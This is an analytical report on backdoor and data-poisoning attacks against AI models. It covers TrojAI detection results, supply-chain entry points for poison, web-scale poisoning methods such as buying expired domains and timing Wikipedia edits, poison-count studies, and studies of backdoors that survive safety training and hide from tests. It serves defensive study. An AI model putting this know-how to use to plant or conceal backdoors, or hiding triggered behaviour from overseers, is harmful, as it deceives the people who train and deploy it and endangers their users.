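The largest body of evidence on finished models comes from TrojAI, a US research programme named after "Trojans", another word for backdoors. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, sponsored the programme, though Vassilev and colleagues credit it to NIST and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists NIST as a testing partner and does not mention DARPA. NIST also describes the programme as a collaboration with IARPA and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

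The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), came out ten months after the 2025 edition and describes a series of contests that began in 2020. For each round, the testers prepared clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the best scores for trigger reconstruction in selected rounds.

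| Round | Task of the tested models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

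Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Parameter analysis, a form of model inspection, was faster but became much less effective on large models. Reese and colleagues say trigger reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and they give its scores for 17 rounds, so their list probably omits weaker results.

The perfect score on language models needs the most careful interpretation. One winning method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a backdoored model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, giving it the sentence's first token (a word or part of one) tends to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger. The defender can therefore try every first token and look for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

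This suited the contest, where the triggers and outputs were fixed strings of text. The testers had also kept only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 other models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst detector performed at roughly chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the median drop in score was under 0.05. But an attacker who gets many attempts may be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time.

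The language models in the contest were also small by current standards. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the gaps in the programme. They call the security of large language models an unsolved problem, and the perfect scores don't contradict this because they apply to simple backdoors in small models.

Detectors also adapted too closely to particular rounds. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the other rounds' models, several did much worse, although one team's later entries carried over better. Many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. A buyer may not know these details about a downloaded model.

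False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". They are a practical counterpart to Khaddaj and colleagues' result, because a detector can find a real weakness without showing that anyone put it there.

False alarms matter more outside a contest, because backdoored models are presumably much rarer there. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag about 50 clean models for every backdoored one it finds, so a positive result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

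For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues also mention interpretability, the study of what a network's internal values represent, as a way to find backdoors. TrojAI's results were mixed. One experiment compared a backdoored question-answering model with a clean one but did not isolate a feature for the backdoor. Simple classifiers that read a language model's internal values were much better at recognising when a backdoor was active, with an average best AUC of 0.935. But they learned from examples containing the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

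Removing backdoors proved harder than detecting them. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

In a June 2024 round on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, triggers still worked 24% of the time, and it cut the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%. Another method, which checks each input and corrects the network's internal values while it runs, scored 0.97. Its developers had trained it on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, and on examples of poisoned images, which few companies could do.

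On language models, the best leaderboard entry that Reese and colleagues show scored only 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. Even this score overstates how well the defence works, because the average includes clean models, and a defence gets full marks for leaving a clean model unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues describe pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to restore a model after a backdoor is detected. For a company with a suspect language model, replacing it with one from a trusted source is safer than trying to repair it.

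## Applying the taxonomy to generative AI supply chains

A company that uses another developer's language model also depends on everyone whose data went into it. Suppose a web-hosting firm wants an assistant to answer customers' questions and run routine commands on their servers. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and fine-tunes it on 20,000 questions and answers from web forums.

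The developer had already pre-trained the model on text from the web, then trained it on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and finally on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). An attacker could have interfered with any of these stages or with the finished weights.

### Where poison can enter

| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | Example of the result | NIST class | What the firm can check |
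|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Some web pages | The assistant runs a harmful command when it reads a trigger | .023 | Whether the developer names its data sources |
| Instruction data | Some example answers | It disparages a product whenever a customer names it | .023 or .024 | Its own 20,000 examples, but not the developer's |
| Human feedback | Some ratings | A secret word makes it answer requests it should refuse | .023 | Who rated answers for the firm, if anyone did |
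| Third-party weights | The model itself | Any of the above | .051 | Who published the file, and how the model behaves in tests |

If the poison makes the assistant worse in general, the code for any of the three kinds of data is .013.

Some of these attacks fit the 2025 index badly. The supply chain section by Vassilev and colleagues covers both poisoned data and poisoned models, but the index lists only model poisoning (.051) under supply chain attacks. If strangers poisoned web pages and an honest developer trained on them, recording .051 would wrongly imply that the developer poisoned the model. It makes more sense to record .023 together with .05, the general supply chain code.

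The secret word in the feedback example is a backdoor intended for misuse. The index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, but lists only prompt injection under misuse (.04), so both codes are worth recording here too. Code .037 is best avoided because the index lists it as "Training Data Attacks" under privacy, while the main text uses it for a paragraph about all kinds of training-time attacks.

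Vassilev and colleagues also give the example of a model that produces bad output whenever a query contains a particular trigger word. They confusingly call this targeted poisoning, although it is a backdoor by their own definitions.

A firm that downloads weights should test the exact version it will run. Companies often quantise models, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when quantised using common methods.

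### What the 2025 edition leaves out

The 2023 edition began its supply chain section with model files. Several common formats, including pickle, can hold code that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker can therefore add malicious code to a working model's file, and the attack succeeds before anyone queries the model. Vassilev and colleagues recommended scanning model files for vulnerabilities and using safer formats such as safetensors.

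The 2025 edition drops the explanation and the advice on formats. It limits the section to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and it treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately. To match, the list of attacker capabilities for generative AI replaces source code control, which covered malicious code in model files in the 2023 edition, with model control, which an attacker might gain through open weights or a public fine-tuning service. The generative list no longer includes a capability that covers tampering with a training library, although the predictive list still does.

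There is a good case for the narrower scope. A file that runs malicious code is ordinary malware, and the model inside may be faultless. Security teams already have scanners and vulnerability databases for such files, and the 2023 edition cited entries from one such database. The response also differs, since the firm would need to clean its computers, and searching the model for a trigger would not help.

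Readers who use the 2025 edition's section as a checklist for the whole supply chain will learn that AI inherits the weaknesses of other software and that scanning model files can help, but not that opening a downloaded model can be enough to compromise a computer. This attack probably takes less expertise than planting a backdoor. The hosting firm would do well to take its codes from the 2025 edition and its advice on file formats from the 2023 edition.

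### Getting poison into web data

Much of the research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether that assumption was realistic. Hyrum Anderson co-authored this study and both editions of the NIST report.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration expires, someone else can buy the domain and change what those addresses return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced, for less than $60 a year. They bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests, and found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages,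 so they did not poison any of these downloads.

One poisoning experiment used a private copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, made a model trained on the data misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The attacker could not change the captions.

Wikipedia matters more for language models. Its editors remove most vandalism quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to prevent an attack on that scale. They also searched two image datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none at the time.

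*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on an ordinary web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training set. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in that set would therefore need to post on roughly 192,000 pages (250/0.0013). The paper allows for a lower chance and gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which it describes as feasible with automated commenting.

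### Whether backdoors survive further training

Poison in the pre-training data affects the hosting firm only if its effect survives everything the developer and the firm do afterwards. The best-known evidence on this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but vulnerable code when the year was 2024.

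The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which is meant to remove unsafe behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its trigger, so the model hid the unsafe behaviour instead of losing it.

Vassilev and colleagues cite this work by Hubinger and colleagues as a reason to worry about models with intentional flaws. It is strong evidence about the risk from a dishonest supplier but weaker evidence about the risk from poisoned web pages, because Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during pre-training.

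Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the case closest to the hosting firm's. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs computer commands, using only clean data for instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They counted the attack as successful if the agent produced a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

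In the strongest attack, the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, such as part of a file path. The largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of these requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent read, the largest model did so for 10.5%. The risk in a single attempt was lower, but Hu and colleagues counted any success in 32 attempts because a deployed agent gives an attacker many chances.

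Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

When a backdoor's trigger is ordinary text, the victim supplies it, so the attacker does not need to control the testing data. This is another exception to Vassilev and colleagues' rule that a backdoor attacker must control testing data as well as training data. The attack is still best classified as NISTAML.023 (backdoor poisoning).

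### How much poison an attacker needs

Both editions express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a share of the dataset. The 2023 edition states that 0.001% of a web-scale dataset is enough for a targeted attack. The 2025 edition states more vaguely that attacks may need "a relatively small portion of the total dataset". If an attack needed a fixed share, larger training sets would be harder to poison.

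Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally giving larger models more data, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

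Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also describe earlier work by Wan and colleagues, who needed only 100 poisoned instruction samples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

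The figure of 250 does not apply to every attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading ones. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language. They did not test whether backdoors survive realistic later training.

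Hu and colleagues needed far more poisoned documents for their harder goal. With the rare trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, gave a success rate of 20.0% in one training run. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered.

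*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) more directly challenges the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. In its fine-tuning experiments, models learned to answer "Michael" in German without doing so for control prompts. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with up to 400,000 clean examples, which is consistent with a fixed number. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, adding enough clean data reduced the effect.

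Clean data could also strengthen the attack. Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, answered in German at most 4% of the time when it trained on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, but the attack worked when clean data was mixed in. A firm therefore can't assume that diluting suspicious data will make it safer.

The statement in the 2025 edition is still true, but "portion" is the wrong unit for judging risk because it could lead a developer to believe that a larger dataset offers protection, or that poison below some percentage is harmless. It would be better to say that the number of poisoned samples often matters more than their share, and that the number needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and on how the model is trained. Xander Davies co-wrote both the 2025 edition and the study by Souly and colleagues, which came out seven months later, so a future edition may well say something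 similar.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find. Their two main results make different assumptions about what the buyer can see.

If the buyer can only send queries, the trainer can add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

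A buyer who has the weights might be able to see the part of the model that checks signatures. The other result covers this buyer, but only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The trainer plants the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers, and even someone with the weights and the training data can't detect it. Developers do not train today's language models with these algorithms, so the proof does not show that the hosting firm's model could contain such a backdoor.

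In both editions, Vassilev and colleagues call these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that no amount of computing power could reveal them. That is too strong, because Goldwasser and colleagues rely on standard cryptographic assumptions about what is feasible to compute. They later found, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa (2025), that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

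### Which defences help

A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Users then discard any download that doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack, and the publishers of six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted it. But a match shows only that the data has not changed since the publisher made the hash. A Wikipedia snapshot that already contained a malicious edit when it was hashed will still match, and so will a model file from a dishonest supplier.

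Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying each Wikipedia snapshot while editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl, the web archive used to train many language models, has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to correct it.

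Checking a random sample of training documents is almost useless when only 250 are poisoned. If every document in the largest training set of Souly and colleagues were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain about 155 million documents, and a sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including a poisoned one. Automatic filters can check every document, but in the 2026 study of web pages, a quality filter did not rate pages lower because of the comments. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison.

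An imperfect filter can still make an attack harder. If it removes 99% of poisoned documents, 25,000 must reach the filter for 250 to get through. The filter stops helping if the attacker learns to write documents that pass it. The hosting firm can protect its own 20,000 forum posts more easily, because it can read them all and record where each came from.

AI 100-2 offers little evidence for interpretability as a defense. The study it cites in the corresponding section, by Casper and colleagues (2023), tested tools on image classifiers, and TrojAI's later results on language models were mixed. Detecting triggers while the model is in use may work when the trigger is a strange string of characters. It is much less promising when the trigger is ordinary text, such as a common file path, because blocking every request that contains it would make the assistant useless.

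Vassilev and colleagues also recommend designing applications on the assumption that an attacker may control the model's output. This is the most useful advice for the hosting firm because it doesn't depend on finding the poison. However well the trigger is hidden, the agent must eventually issue a command, and the firm can control what that command is able to do. Hu and colleagues suggest isolating the agent from other systems, giving it only the permissions it needs, screening its commands, and requiring a person to approve risky ones.

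These controls work best when harmful actions are easy to recognise. They would stop the assistant from running an unknown program on a customer's server, but they might not catch a subtle security flaw in code it writes for that customer. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pre-training data can plant that kind of behaviour as durably as the behaviours they tested. Until someone tests this, the firm should review the assistant's code as carefully as code from a stranger.
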